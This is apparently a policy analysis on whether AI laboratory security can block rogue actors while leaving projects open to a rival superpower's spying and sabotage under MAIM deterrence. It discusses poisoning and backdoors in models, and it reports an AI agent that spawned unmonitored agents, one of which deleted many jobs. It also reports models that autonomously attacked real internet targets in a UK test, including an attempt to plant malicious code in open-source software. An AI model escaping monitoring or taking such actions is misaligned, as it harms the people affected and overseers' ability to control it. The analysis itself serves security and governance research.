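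The table assumes that a laboratory has strict versions of these measures and that they work as designed. "Blocks" means the measure closes the main route by itself, "hinders" means it makes the act harder or closes some routes, and "untouched" means it makes little or no difference. Neither RAND nor Thiergart and colleagues grade their measures this way, so the entries are inferences from what each measure does. Theft has its own column, separate from other covert sabotage. Broader hostilities have no column because their targets lie outside the project and all six families of measures leave them untouched.

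| Family | Espionage | Theft of weights | Covert tampering | Overt cyberattack | Kinetic strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated networks | Hinders: ends remote access, but people still talk | Hinders: leaves insiders and portable disks | Hinders: ends remote access, but outside data still comes in | Hinders: shields the training network, not the power plant | Untouched: the building is as easy to hit as before |
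| Limits on outgoing data | Untouched: a short report fits under the cap | Blocks: a full copy would take years | Untouched: the cap applies to what leaves, not what enters | Untouched: the attacker needs to take nothing out | Untouched: no data has to move |
| Restricted access | Hinders: fewer people see the whole project | Hinders: nobody can copy the weights alone | Hinders: changes need a second person | Hinders: fewer accounts to seize, but utilities are outside | Untouched: attackers need no account |
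| Vetted staff | Hinders: fewer recruits for a foreign service | Hinders: fewer insiders willing to steal | Hinders: fewer insiders willing to tamper | Untouched: the attack can come entirely from outside | Untouched: attackers need no insider |
| Trusted hardware | Hinders: closes bugged chips and tapped cables | Hinders: weights are unreadable outside the chip | Hinders: chips reject unsigned code, but accept bad data | Hinders: protects the chips, not their cooling | Untouched: a secure chip is no harder to destroy |
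| Protected facilities | Hinders: stops eavesdropping, not satellite photographs | Hinders: keeps intruders from the machines | Hinders: keeps intruders from the machines | Untouched: walls don't stop attacks on remote utilities | Untouched: the walls are built against spies |

Measures that only hinder a rival can still add up. If five independent measures each stopped half of all attempts, only about 3 in 100 would get past all five. RAND applies the same logic in asking for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Real measures are less independent, because a single well-placed insider can defeat several of them. Still, the columns for espionage and tampering contain enough obstacles that a rival would lose many of its present opportunities. The last column has six "untouched" entries, and those six measures would not hinder that form of sabotage however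 well the laboratory carried them out.

Of the measures in the table, caps on outgoing data best fit a strategy that includes both recommendations. They stop theft, the one act that spreads a dangerous model, and leave every other rung unchanged. Isolated networks fit worst, since they interfere with spying, tampering and part of the cyberattack rung as well as theft. A drafter who has to limit security for the sake of MAIM should therefore favour caps and be more careful about isolation. But a cap needs some isolation to work, because thieves will take the weights out through any connection it does not cover.

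Security measures would also hinder espionage less than their number suggests, because a rival that can no longer copy a model might still learn how its builders made it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report, covers the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. It lists 44 ways to obtain these insights and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some insights away. RAND considers them harder to protect than weights because they are spread across documents, messages and people's heads.

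### Tampering is a separate problem from theft

Most work on AI lab security is about keeping secrets. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, address unauthorised changes to a model, which they think have received too little attention from companies and governments. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might behave normally until it meets a particular trigger or, if capable enough, pursue the attacker's interests all the time.

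Training data is the weak point because developers collect much of it from public sources, where an attacker can plant harmful material without entering the laboratory. Network isolation and staff vetting don't prevent this. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, adds that hidden triggers stay dormant in normal testing and that it is impractical for any one organisation to check fully all the outside data and models it uses.

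Under the SL5 draft, laboratories would hold all outside data in a separate area, screen it automatically, and have people review anything flagged. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated adversaries, and they call for more research. A superpower could therefore still covertly tamper to some extent with even a laboratory that met the whole draft.

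This helps MAIM less than it seems to. An outsider who poisons public data can't control whether the developer selects it, whether the filters remove it, or what effect it has. Deterrence also needs damage that slows the project, and Banerjee and Aarne think a loss of capability is relatively easy to notice in ordinary performance tests. Subversion is harder to detect, but it would give the attacker influence over a working model rather than stop the project. A state that secretly controlled its rival's superintelligence would itself be making a bid for dominance.

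An attacker with inside access can do more damage, but the developer can recover. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training and record its performance, so they can spot crude changes to the weights and return to an earlier copy. The delay is roughly the work done since the last clean copy plus the time it takes to find the fault. If someone corrupts a 90-day training run on day 30 and the developer notices on day 80, the project loses 50 days plus the time spent investigating. If the developer notices on day 31, the project loses very little.

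Measures that detect tampering therefore weaken covert sabotage even when they don't keep the saboteur out. Delaney's forecast about MAIM concerns sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. Spoiling a single run would often cause a shorter delay, so a rival would have to spoil several, and by then the developer would be looking for tampering.

Tampering with a model's weights is harder to detect during training than afterward. Once a model is finished, its owner can take a digital fingerprint of the weights and check later that nothing has changed. During training the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest making training runs exactly repeatable so that auditors could rerun and check them, but this needs more research. Keeping a full record of every step would take an enormous amount of storage.

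They leave out attacks that slow AI development by causing faults in the systems that run the training, which would suit MAIM well. They call such attacks "quite plausible", especially in an intense race between the United States and China. The slowdown might look like ordinary bad luck, so performance tests on the finished model would be a weaker defence. Isolation, signed code and restricted access would all make these attacks harder, and of everything in the tampering column, losing this option would probably weaken MAIM most.

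### Weight security can help a saboteur

Several measures that protect the weights make a project easier to disable. The clearest case is the SL5 draft's rule that each Weight Enclave must be in a single facility. A laboratory may have several enclaves, but it can't connect them directly over a network and must move large amounts of data between them on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training one model across distant sites infeasible. A project that followed the rule would probably concentrate its most important work in one place, where a single strike or power failure could stop it.

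Backups raise a similar problem. A spare copy of the weights in a distant vault is a cheap way to protect against fire, tampering and missiles, but thieves could also steal it. RAND lists stealing extra, less secure copies among the ways thieves succeed, and recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. At SL5 it also rules out any means of recovering lost encryption keys, so destroying the keys would destroy the model as surely as destroying the disks.

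RAND's SL5 limits a laboratory to hardware it develops itself or buys from an extremely reliable source. This makes it harder to slip a compromised chip into the data centre, but a laboratory with few acceptable suppliers is easier to cut off from chips. Thiergart and colleagues want several suppliers where that is feasible, but it often isn't for the most advanced AI chips.

These effects make the two recommendations more compatible than the idea of a dial suggests, because a government could make the weights harder to steal while leaving the project as exposed to disruption as before, or more exposed. A laboratory's managers would be unlikely to welcome this, and once they understood it they would probably want to spend money on backups and spare capacity. Anyone proposing a strategy that relied on the side effects of weight security would have to explain why the managers shouldn't buy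 that protection.

### Power, cooling and chip supply

An AI data centre depends on power stations and reservoirs that its owner doesn't control and that a guard at the server hall doesn't protect. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* (2026), by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, predicts that a single training run will soon need up to a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a city. Some larger data centres use up to 5 million gallons of water a day.

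Thiergart and colleagues list availability as an objective, but none of the 43 controls in their draft keeps outside power or cooling running. The special electrical equipment it requires is meant to stop spies from working out what the machines are doing from the power they draw. Later versions may fill the gap, since the draft covers only part of what SL5 needs and is meant to build on existing government standards.

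Commercial pressure already gives data centres some protection against power cuts. They typically have backup generators and batteries because outages lose them customers, so Banerjee and Aarne think the market serves availability well. That is fair for accidents and ordinary blackouts, but a company has much less reason to prepare for a hostile state that intends to keep its power off for months. RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt critical infrastructure in the United States. Utilities could improve their defences, but this would be a separate programme run by different people.

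Similarly, a laboratory can inspect a delivered chip to check whether it is genuine, but inspection can't make a blocked delivery arrive. Blocking deliveries would not stop a project that already had enough chips, so it works best early or against a project that needs to keep growing.

### Missiles

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iranian missiles and drones struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, disrupting banks and payment services. A month later another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Iran then declared eighteen large technology companies legitimate targets.

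The attacks show that a state with far fewer resources than a superpower can hit a data centre and may be willing to. They are weaker evidence about MAIM because Iran was already at war, its targets were close by, and it was punishing American companies and their customers rather than trying to stop a training run. According to the Modern War Institute article, most American and Chinese data centres are inside their own countries, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

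*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, goes further and argues that neither the United States nor China could carry out MAIM's basic threat without nuclear weapons. If that is right, "untouched" in the last column of the table should give supporters of MAIM little reassurance, because it means only that weight security would not stop the strike. The attacker would still have to get through the victim's air defences, hit enough sites to matter, and accept the risk of a major war.

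Developers are planning very large data center campuses, including an eleven-gigawatt one in Texas. This helps an attacker somewhat, because it concentrates computing power in a few fixed places. A strike on one campus could destroy years of investment. A model would survive if its owner had kept a copy elsewhere, but the owner would need other chips to run it.

### Could data centres go underground?

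Data centres could be put underground to defend them against missiles. If this were practical, the threat of kinetic attacks would be a much less reliable deterrent than it looks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that it isn't practical, estimating that construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre and cost several hundred billion dollars.

The time estimate is a more persuasive objection than the cost. If a data centre normally took two years to build, the underground version would take six to ten. A government that expected superintelligence within five years would gain nothing from it, and its rivals would probably notice the digging and have years to respond. Three hundred billion dollars would pay for nearly nineteen sites like a $16 billion one planned in Michigan, but a government that thought its survival was at stake might pay it.

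The newsletter Data Center Richness describes a data centre about 100 feet below Stockholm and reports that several countries at war have moved command systems underground. It also says such facilities are difficult and expensive to build. These examples show that computers can run in a bunker, but not that a training cluster of more than 100,000 AI chips can. A traditional data centre might use twenty megawatts, so a one-gigawatt site would need fifty times as much power.

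Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so a buried one-gigawatt site would need large cooling equipment at the surface. It would also need power lines and probably a power station there. An attacker who couldn't reach the chips could force them to shut down by attacking this surface equipment. Burial would therefore do more to protect the most expensive equipment and shorten repairs than to keep the project running. The case against burial weakens if useful training comes to need far fewer chips, or if the race lasts for decades.

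A country could also make its AI industry more resilient to attack without burying it. It could do this fairly quickly by spreading its chips over many ordinary sites and keeping spare parts and reserve power. A laboratory following the SL5 draft would find it difficult to spread its chips, because each Weight Enclave must stay in one building. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry as a whole more resilient, which they think would help deter conflict. They therefore disagree with MAIM about whether vulnerability is stabilising.

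## Ask whether one security level can stop terrorists and admit a superpower

A few measures, such as caps on outgoing data, stop theft without hindering sabotage. Most measures hinder both, and a strategy that simply asks laboratories for "good security" includes them all. Whether that can work depends on Barnett and Scher's condition that security be strong enough to stop non-state actors but weak enough for rival states to see and sabotage the work. The condition is easier to test when split into two thresholds.

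### A floor and a ceiling

The floor is the lowest level of security that keeps rogue actors from stealing the weights. The ceiling is the highest level at which a rival superpower can still spy on the project and covertly sabotage it. A laboratory satisfies both recommendations if its security is at or between these levels, which is possible only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling. Otherwise, any laboratory secure enough to keep rogue actors out would keep the superpower out too.

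The minimum security level must stop the most capable rogue actor, since a theft by any of them is enough to spread the model. The maximum must still let in the least capable rival that the regime has to reassure. Adding another rogue actor or rival can therefore narrow the range of acceptable levels but never widen it. The maximum matters only for spying and covert sabotage, because weight security doesn't prevent missile strikes.

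RAND's security levels give rough values for both the floor and the ceiling. SL3 should withstand well-resourced terrorists and insiders, so it is the natural floor if nobody else counts as a rogue. SL4 should withstand many intelligence agencies, so the floor rises to SL4 if the rogues include a pariah state with a capable agency. The ceiling depends on how hard the rival tries. SL4 should stop most operations that a superpower can mount more than 100 times a year, so a rival that relies on such operations needs laboratories to stay at SL3. A rival that makes a laboratory one of its top priorities could probably still get in at SL4, but not at SL5.

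| Who counts as a rogue actor | Levels that work if the rival relies on routine operations | Levels that work if the rival mounts a top-priority operation |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists and insiders | SL3 only | SL3 or SL4 |
| Pariah states as well | None | SL4 only |

Only one of the four combinations is impossible, but a drafter could easily end up with it because *Superintelligence Strategy* lists pariah states as rogues, and a rival that has to watch several laboratories for years would presumably rely mostly on routine means. Even a superpower has only a handful of top priorities at a time.

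The table relies on RAND's scale being accurate, but RAND's experts disagreed so widely that the ceiling could be below SL3, which would leave no range, or there could be no ceiling for a determined superpower.

The ceiling may also fall over time. Barnett and Scher ask whether states can keep sabotaging each other, given that each attack uses up a method and prompts the victim to close the gap. If they can't, a laboratory could leave the range just by fixing the flaws its rivals had exploited. Their floor is also higher than the table's, because they want to protect "key secrets" as well as weights. Protecting secrets matters little against terrorists, who couldn't afford to train a frontier model from stolen ideas, but it matters more against a state that has some chips.

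### How unequal the attackers have to be

No laboratory can be certain of keeping an attacker out, so both thresholds are about probabilities. Suppose twenty groups each try to steal a model once a year for five years, making 100 attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To bring that down to 5%, the laboratory has to cut each attempt's chance of success to about 1 in 2,000.

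Sabotage has to be far more reliable than that. In the earlier example, with a punishment worth half as much as the lead, sabotage had to succeed about 66% of the time to deter a state from racing. A rival that can try ten times needs about a 10% chance of success on each attempt to reach that rate. The superpower's attempts therefore have to be roughly 200 times as likely to succeed as the rogue actors' at the same laboratory.

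These numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent, because one undiscovered flaw might let in several thieves. Still, a difference of that size seems plausible between a criminal gang and the attacker described in the draft SL5 standard, who has about 1,000 people and a budget of up to $1 billion. It is much less plausible between a superpower and a smaller state with an experienced hacking service.

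### Pariah states

Hendrycks and colleagues mention one such state, North Korea, which they say has taken billions through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft, though they use these thefts to illustrate what an escaped AI might do. They also warn that a clear escalation ladder has little value if "rogue regimes" obtain large numbers of AI chips, because MAIM works only if rational actors control the dangerous capabilities.

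Yet the strategy's target for weight security is to stop well-resourced terrorist organisations and ideological insiders, as distinct from the world's most capable states. North Korea, which the strategy counts as a rogue state, belongs to neither group. A laboratory could meet the target and still lose its weights to the North Korean government.

The simplest fix is to raise the target to SL4. That leaves only one level that can both stop terrorists and admit a superpower, and rivals could get in only if they were willing to mount top-priority operations.

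A drafter who finds that too narrow could rely on other parts of the strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips and stop smugglers, and a state with few chips couldn't use stolen weights to start an intelligence recursion. But running a trained model takes far less computing power than training one, so chip controls would do less to stop a pariah state from using a stolen model to help design a weapon.

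The threat of punishment might also deter pariah states, which, unlike a terrorist cell, have territory and leaders to threaten. But existing threats and sanctions haven't kept North Korea from stealing money, and it might expect to get away with stealing weights as well. It would probably be more cautious about using the weights in an attack that others could trace to it, but it could also sell them.

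A drafter could also remove pariah states from the list of rogues. That would be consistent, but it would give up part of the purpose of nonproliferation, and the drafter should say so openly in the strategy.

### Leakers and recruited spies

The security target includes defending against ideological insiders, such as an employee who believes that everyone should have access to powerful AI. But MAIM makes use of insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues list "well-placed or extorted insiders" among the means of covert sabotage. They also describe a researcher who visits an adversarial country and is pressured by officials there to disclose research ideas before being allowed to leave.

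The leaker acts from conviction and the researcher from fear, but both are authorised people misusing their access. Even if a laboratory worries about only one of them, most of its controls will apply to both. For example, a rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights applies whatever the motive, as does software that flags unusual behaviour by staff.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to define this line in writing. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, which include measures against theft of the weights. On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The narrower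 standard still covered ordinary employees.

The change limits what Anthropic promises to stop, but it doesn't give anyone a new way to reach the weights. A recruited spy still needs a colleague's approval. A foreign service keeps some advantage because it can recruit two people and coordinate them, while an ideologue has to find an accomplice alone and risks being reported. Controls on insiders therefore raise security against both spies and leakers, but probably more against leakers, as the strategy requires. How much more depends on how many staff a rival can recruit, and neither the laboratory nor its government is likely to know that.

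### Who guards the stolen copy?

Hendrycks and colleagues consider theft by a rival superpower less serious than public release of weights that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. They reason that terrorists are far more likely than superpowers to create biological weapons. That reasoning holds for the theft itself, but terrorists would then have a second place from which they could steal the weights.

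Suppose rogue actors have a 5% chance each year of getting the weights from the American laboratory and a 20% chance of getting the Chinese copy. The chance that they get at least one of the two is 1 − (0.95 × 0.80), or 24%. If the Americans cut their own risk to 1%, the total falls only to about 21%. The minimum level of security therefore has to hold for every copy, including a third if Russia also steals the weights.

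A Chinese security service that stole an American model would probably guard it much better than Chinese companies guard their own. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an essay on preventing the theft of AI models, notes that most known frontier Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and have no protection at all. That is some reason to worry about how secure a stolen copy would be, but the companies chose to release those models, while a security service would have every reason to hide a stolen one.

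But a hidden copy does little to narrow the American lead. To catch up, China would have to let engineers at several companies or institutes work with it. That would make the theft more useful for deterrence, but it would also make the copy harder to keep from terrorists, because each organization would add people and machines that could leak it.

Two of Hendrycks and colleagues' proposals could help. They want states to agree not to release the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist, and this agreement could cover stolen models as easily as domestic ones. They also propose urging China to safeguard its AI chips, citing the precedent of the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to contain unsecured nuclear and chemical materials in Russia after the Soviet collapse. Helping China secure stolen weights would be much more awkward, since China would first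 have to admit the theft.

Preventing the second copy altogether would be better. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies announce, truthfully or as a bluff, that they have put hidden backdoors in their weights. This would mostly worry a government that planned to run a stolen model inside its own systems. A terrorist who wanted help with one attack would have less to fear. The announcement might therefore discourage a superpower from stealing the weights while leaving it free to spy and sabotage, but would do little to keep terrorists out.

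### What laboratories say they can withstand

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is close to the security target in *Superintelligence Strategy*. It covers hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state-sponsored hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It doesn't cover states that develop new attacks for a particular victim. That presumably excludes North Korea's best hackers, so Anthropic's policy has the same pariah-state gap as the paper.

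In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger summarises the company's latest account of its defences. According to this summary, Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet withstand sophisticated insiders or states using novel attacks. That would include OpenAI and Google, although Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its competitors.

Outside estimates agree fairly well. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, a few might be starting on SL4, and some were much further behind. The reviews that the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The methods differ, so the comparison is loose, but the leading companies don't seem to have advanced much in a year and a half.

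By these estimates, the leading laboratories are close to the lower of the two possible floors, and others are below it. For now, a government can press every laboratory to reach SL3 without exceeding either ceiling in the table. The conflict will matter in practice when someone has to decide whether laboratories should go on to SL4.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a higher minimum level of security for more dangerous models. For a model that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that the whole industry guard against opportunistic theft. For a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, or that could automate AI research, it recommends security at roughly SL4.

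Anthropic does not commit to reaching SL4 on its own, because it thinks one company can't make the industry safe while others race ahead. But its plans include research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and if that research succeeded, Anthropic's security would exceed both ceilings.

The policy also contains an exception that looks a little like MAIM's. Anthropic would set the security level by the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Actors inside such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. A superpower would therefore stop counting as a threat only after it had accepted enforceable rules, whereas MAIM relies on leaving projects exposed before such rules exist. A pariah state that refused to join would still count as a threat, so laboratories might need SL4 even after an agreement between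 the United States and China.

The number of attempts is likely to grow. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* argues that stealing weights becomes more attractive as the company closes other routes, such as by checking customers more strictly and making it harder to train a rival model on Claude's answers. If the 100 attempts in the earlier example became 200, the laboratory would have to reduce each attempt's chance of success to about 1 in 4,000 to keep the overall risk the same. Anthropic also expects its defences to become harder to maintain as it adds data centres from providers whose security varies.

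### Thefts and intrusions since 2024

None of the recent incidents described here is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, but they give some idea of which attackers break in and how far they get.

Thiergart mentions a 2024 case in which an engineer at Google, which many people regard as a leader in security, turned out to have taken more than 500 documents. She says they concerned chip design. The engineer didn't need advanced hacking because he already worked there. The case supports RAND's view that know-how is harder to contain than weights.

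In April 2026, contractors working for Anthropic's data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that let them use several models. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. They had access to it for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out, and the contractors never accessed the weights. Weight security would not have prevented this, so unauthorized people can still use a dangerous model even if the laboratory's security is above the floor. Disabling a key ends this kind of access, but it would not stop someone who had stolen the weights from using the model.

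A more determined attempt failed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that had previously attacked hotel booking and financial platforms. The group took production keys from an AI vendor, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen ways to get it, but none worked. This is modest evidence that current defences can stop capable criminals, although the group was after access rather than a copy of the weights.

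In another incident, which involved no attacker, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that the company's monitoring didn't cover, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but can't confirm it, because there is no record to check. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident. A saboteur who reached the same cluster could have done similar damage and left just as little evidence, so security in at least part of the laboratory was well below the ceiling.

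### How AI moves both thresholds

AI helps attackers, which shifts the range of security levels that would stop rogue actors but admit a superpower. If rogue actors become better hackers, laboratories need stronger security to keep them out, so the bottom of the range rises. If a superpower's hackers improve, they can get past stronger security, so the top rises too. The range stays the same width if both improve equally, and narrows if AI helps rogue actors more.

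RAND's labels can hide this movement. A laboratory is at SL3 if it can withstand certain kinds of attacker, so it may fall below SL3 without changing anything if those attackers improve. An analyst following the thresholds over time should therefore track particular security measures and which attackers get past them.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that weaker attackers are gaining more from AI than stronger ones. Its investigators conclude that AI has "collapsed" the gap in labour and tools that used to separate state-sponsored operations from individuals. One French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think-tanks, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform. A group in Changsha, China, that included two undergraduates used Claude to search for unknown flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible ones in one month.

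AI is helping states as well. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild it until it went undetected. But states could always hire people to do this work, which most hacktivists couldn't.

These cases don't establish that a lone hacker can now steal model weights. Anthropic picked them because they were notable, and most of the victims were organisations with far weaker defences than a frontier laboratory's. But the attackers used Anthropic's less capable models, not the Mythos class, so the strongest models may have a larger effect.

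Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview was partly an attempt to control who benefited from it first. In April 2026 the company withheld the model from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. According to *Overview*, an unofficial guide to the model, this was the first time Anthropic had published a system card (its detailed account of a model's abilities and risks) without making the model generally available.

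Keeping such a model from rogue actors stops the floor from rising for a while. Using it to repair software is less convenient for MAIM, because a repaired flaw is closed to everyone, and a superpower may lose a way into a laboratory that it had been saving for a crisis. The programme therefore helps keep terrorists out but also makes a rival's spying harder, though nobody designed it as part of a deterrence strategy.

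Wider access to such models would probably help most rogue actors more than superpowers. According to Anthropic, hacking operations used to be limited by the supply of working exploits, which are attacks built around a particular software flaw, and the supply of people skilled enough to use them. A model that can supply both would give most rogue actors capabilities they lack and superpowers already have.

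However, the restriction may not gain much time. The blogger who summarised Anthropic's August report thinks that the unrestricted model GLM 5.3 was already as capable as the later Mythos 5. He offers no evidence for this, but even if unrestricted models trail by several months, rogue actors will not have to wait long.

Stolen weights would speed this up. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and some safeguards removed. In ten of the runs, a model acted on its own against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, the model picked the wrong target and tried to slip malicious code into an open-source software project. A thief could also remove a stolen model's safeguards. One successful theft would therefore give rogue actors a better tool for attacking every other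 laboratory, and the minimum security those laboratories need would rise.

Defenders also use AI, and it may eventually help them more than it helps attackers. In a working draft from July 2026, the AI security policy writer ekr (2026) judges that the situation now favours attackers and may do so for some time. Better defences would raise a laboratory's security, perhaps past the ceiling, without changing the gap between the two kinds of attacker.

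A superpower has some advantages that no AI model can give a criminal gang. It can place agents inside a company, put pressure on employees' families, and tamper with equipment before delivery. If AI narrows the gap in hacking ability, the range of security levels that stop terrorists but admit a superpower will depend increasingly on these older methods. Strict vetting and hardware inspection would then weaken MAIM more than they do now.

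### How to notice that the range has closed

If a laboratory's security becomes too strong to admit a superpower or too weak to stop terrorists, the laboratory could in principle adjust it. But if there is no longer any level of security that would stop terrorists and still admit a superpower, the strategy has to give up one of its recommendations.

The most direct test is to have two teams attack the same laboratory, with its permission. One team would have the money, tools and AI models available to the strongest rogue actor on the strategy's list. The other would have the resources of a major intelligence agency. If the first team fails and the second succeeds, the laboratory's security is in the range the strategy requires. If both succeed, its security is too weak to stop rogue actors, and if both fail, it is too strong to let a superpower in.

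To find out whether the range has closed, the laboratory would fix the weaknesses the first team had used, doing no more than necessary, and let both teams try again. The range is still open if some combination of fixes stops the first team but not the second; otherwise it has closed. The laboratory should repeat the test whenever much better hacking models become available, since a result from before Mythos Preview would be a poor guide to what today's attackers can do.

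The test is imperfect because only a government could assemble the second team, and an American agency may be better or worse than a Chinese one at getting into an American laboratory. China knows whether it can get in but won't say, while the United States knows more about the laboratory's defences but can't count the intrusions it has missed. Neither government can locate the ceiling with much confidence, so a drafter who finds only a narrow range should assume that there might be no security level that meets both requirements.

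Changes in what laboratories promise are easier to follow. If Anthropic extended its security standard to cover state attackers with novel methods, it would be announcing that it meant to exceed the ceiling. Its published plans have already moved in that direction. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It aims to complete a major hardening of its systems against both theft and interference with training by July 2027. MATS, a research training programme, says that Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier laboratories and aims to work out a path to facilities secure against states by 2028.

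Anthropic's investigators report that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. If lone attackers regularly do what only states could do a few years earlier, the difference in ability that the range depends on is shrinking. A laboratory will also find it harder to tolerate a superpower's spies while expelling terrorists, because its staff can't tell which group an intruder belongs to.

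The absence of reported thefts is much weaker evidence, because a laboratory that fails to notice thefts will report none, just like one that prevents them. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview had access for two weeks before Anthropic acted. A thief who copied the weights could be harder to detect, since they would have no reason to come back.

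## Check what a rival could still see of a secured project

Under MAIM, a superpower has to do more than get spies into a laboratory. It also has to learn, early enough to act, that the project has crossed a red line, meaning an activity that will provoke a response. Some of the evidence is out in the open, and weight security cannot hide it. The rest exists only inside the laboratory, and good security will keep most of it from a rival.

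### What shows from outside

Large data centres are easy to spot. Epoch AI, a research group, catalogues the biggest ones from satellite images, permits and other public sources. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), mentions a firm that sells similar tracking to businesses. An intelligence agency can presumably do better. Epoch's estimates of a site's power are rough, though. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch bases them on the site's cooling fans, and the true cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate.

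Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that such methods fail for data centres smaller than about 10 megawatts, enough power for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. In a test they cite, software searching satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 of these chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket.

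A rival could also trace chip sales. Epoch has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That gives a rough but high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

A state might succeed in hiding a fairly large site. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce, so a state might generate it in secret. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building is easier than putting it under the sea or in a mine, because deliveries and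 staff would attract no attention.

A rival therefore can't rule out a second, secret project. But the leading projects are not secret, and any rival will notice a campus that draws a gigawatt. Finding out what the chips inside are doing is harder.

A rival could learn a little from a project's electricity use. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the power they draw rises and falls in a regular beat. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that follows this beat as it drifts. On simulated data, it recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise they tried hid about 13% of runs for a whole day, but in small-scale tests it required roughly two to four times as much computing power to get the same result.

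An inspector could make good use of such a meter, but a spy would first have to attach one to a guarded site's power supply. The draft SL5 standard also calls for electrical equipment that stops outsiders from inferring activity from power use. Even with a perfect reading, a rival couldn't tell whether an intelligence recursion had begun, because a training run produces the same power pattern whether a person or an AI system designed it. And when AI systems are reading papers and writing code, they are running rather than being trained, which from outside might look like heavy use of the company's chatbot.

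Released models show what a company could do some time ago. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, discusses an unreleased system called Model 2. It was only about a month of progress ahead on a general index of ability, but it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. A rival would care about the gap on the second test, and outsiders know of it only because Anthropic chose to mention the model.

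### What only insiders know

To recognise an intelligence recursion, a rival needs to know how much of the research AI systems are doing and how much faster the models are improving as a result. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to find this out at Anthropic in 2026 with the company's cooperation. Over 11 weeks, a small team interviewed about 15 employees and examined employee surveys, data on computing and staffing, and internal results for released and unreleased models. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

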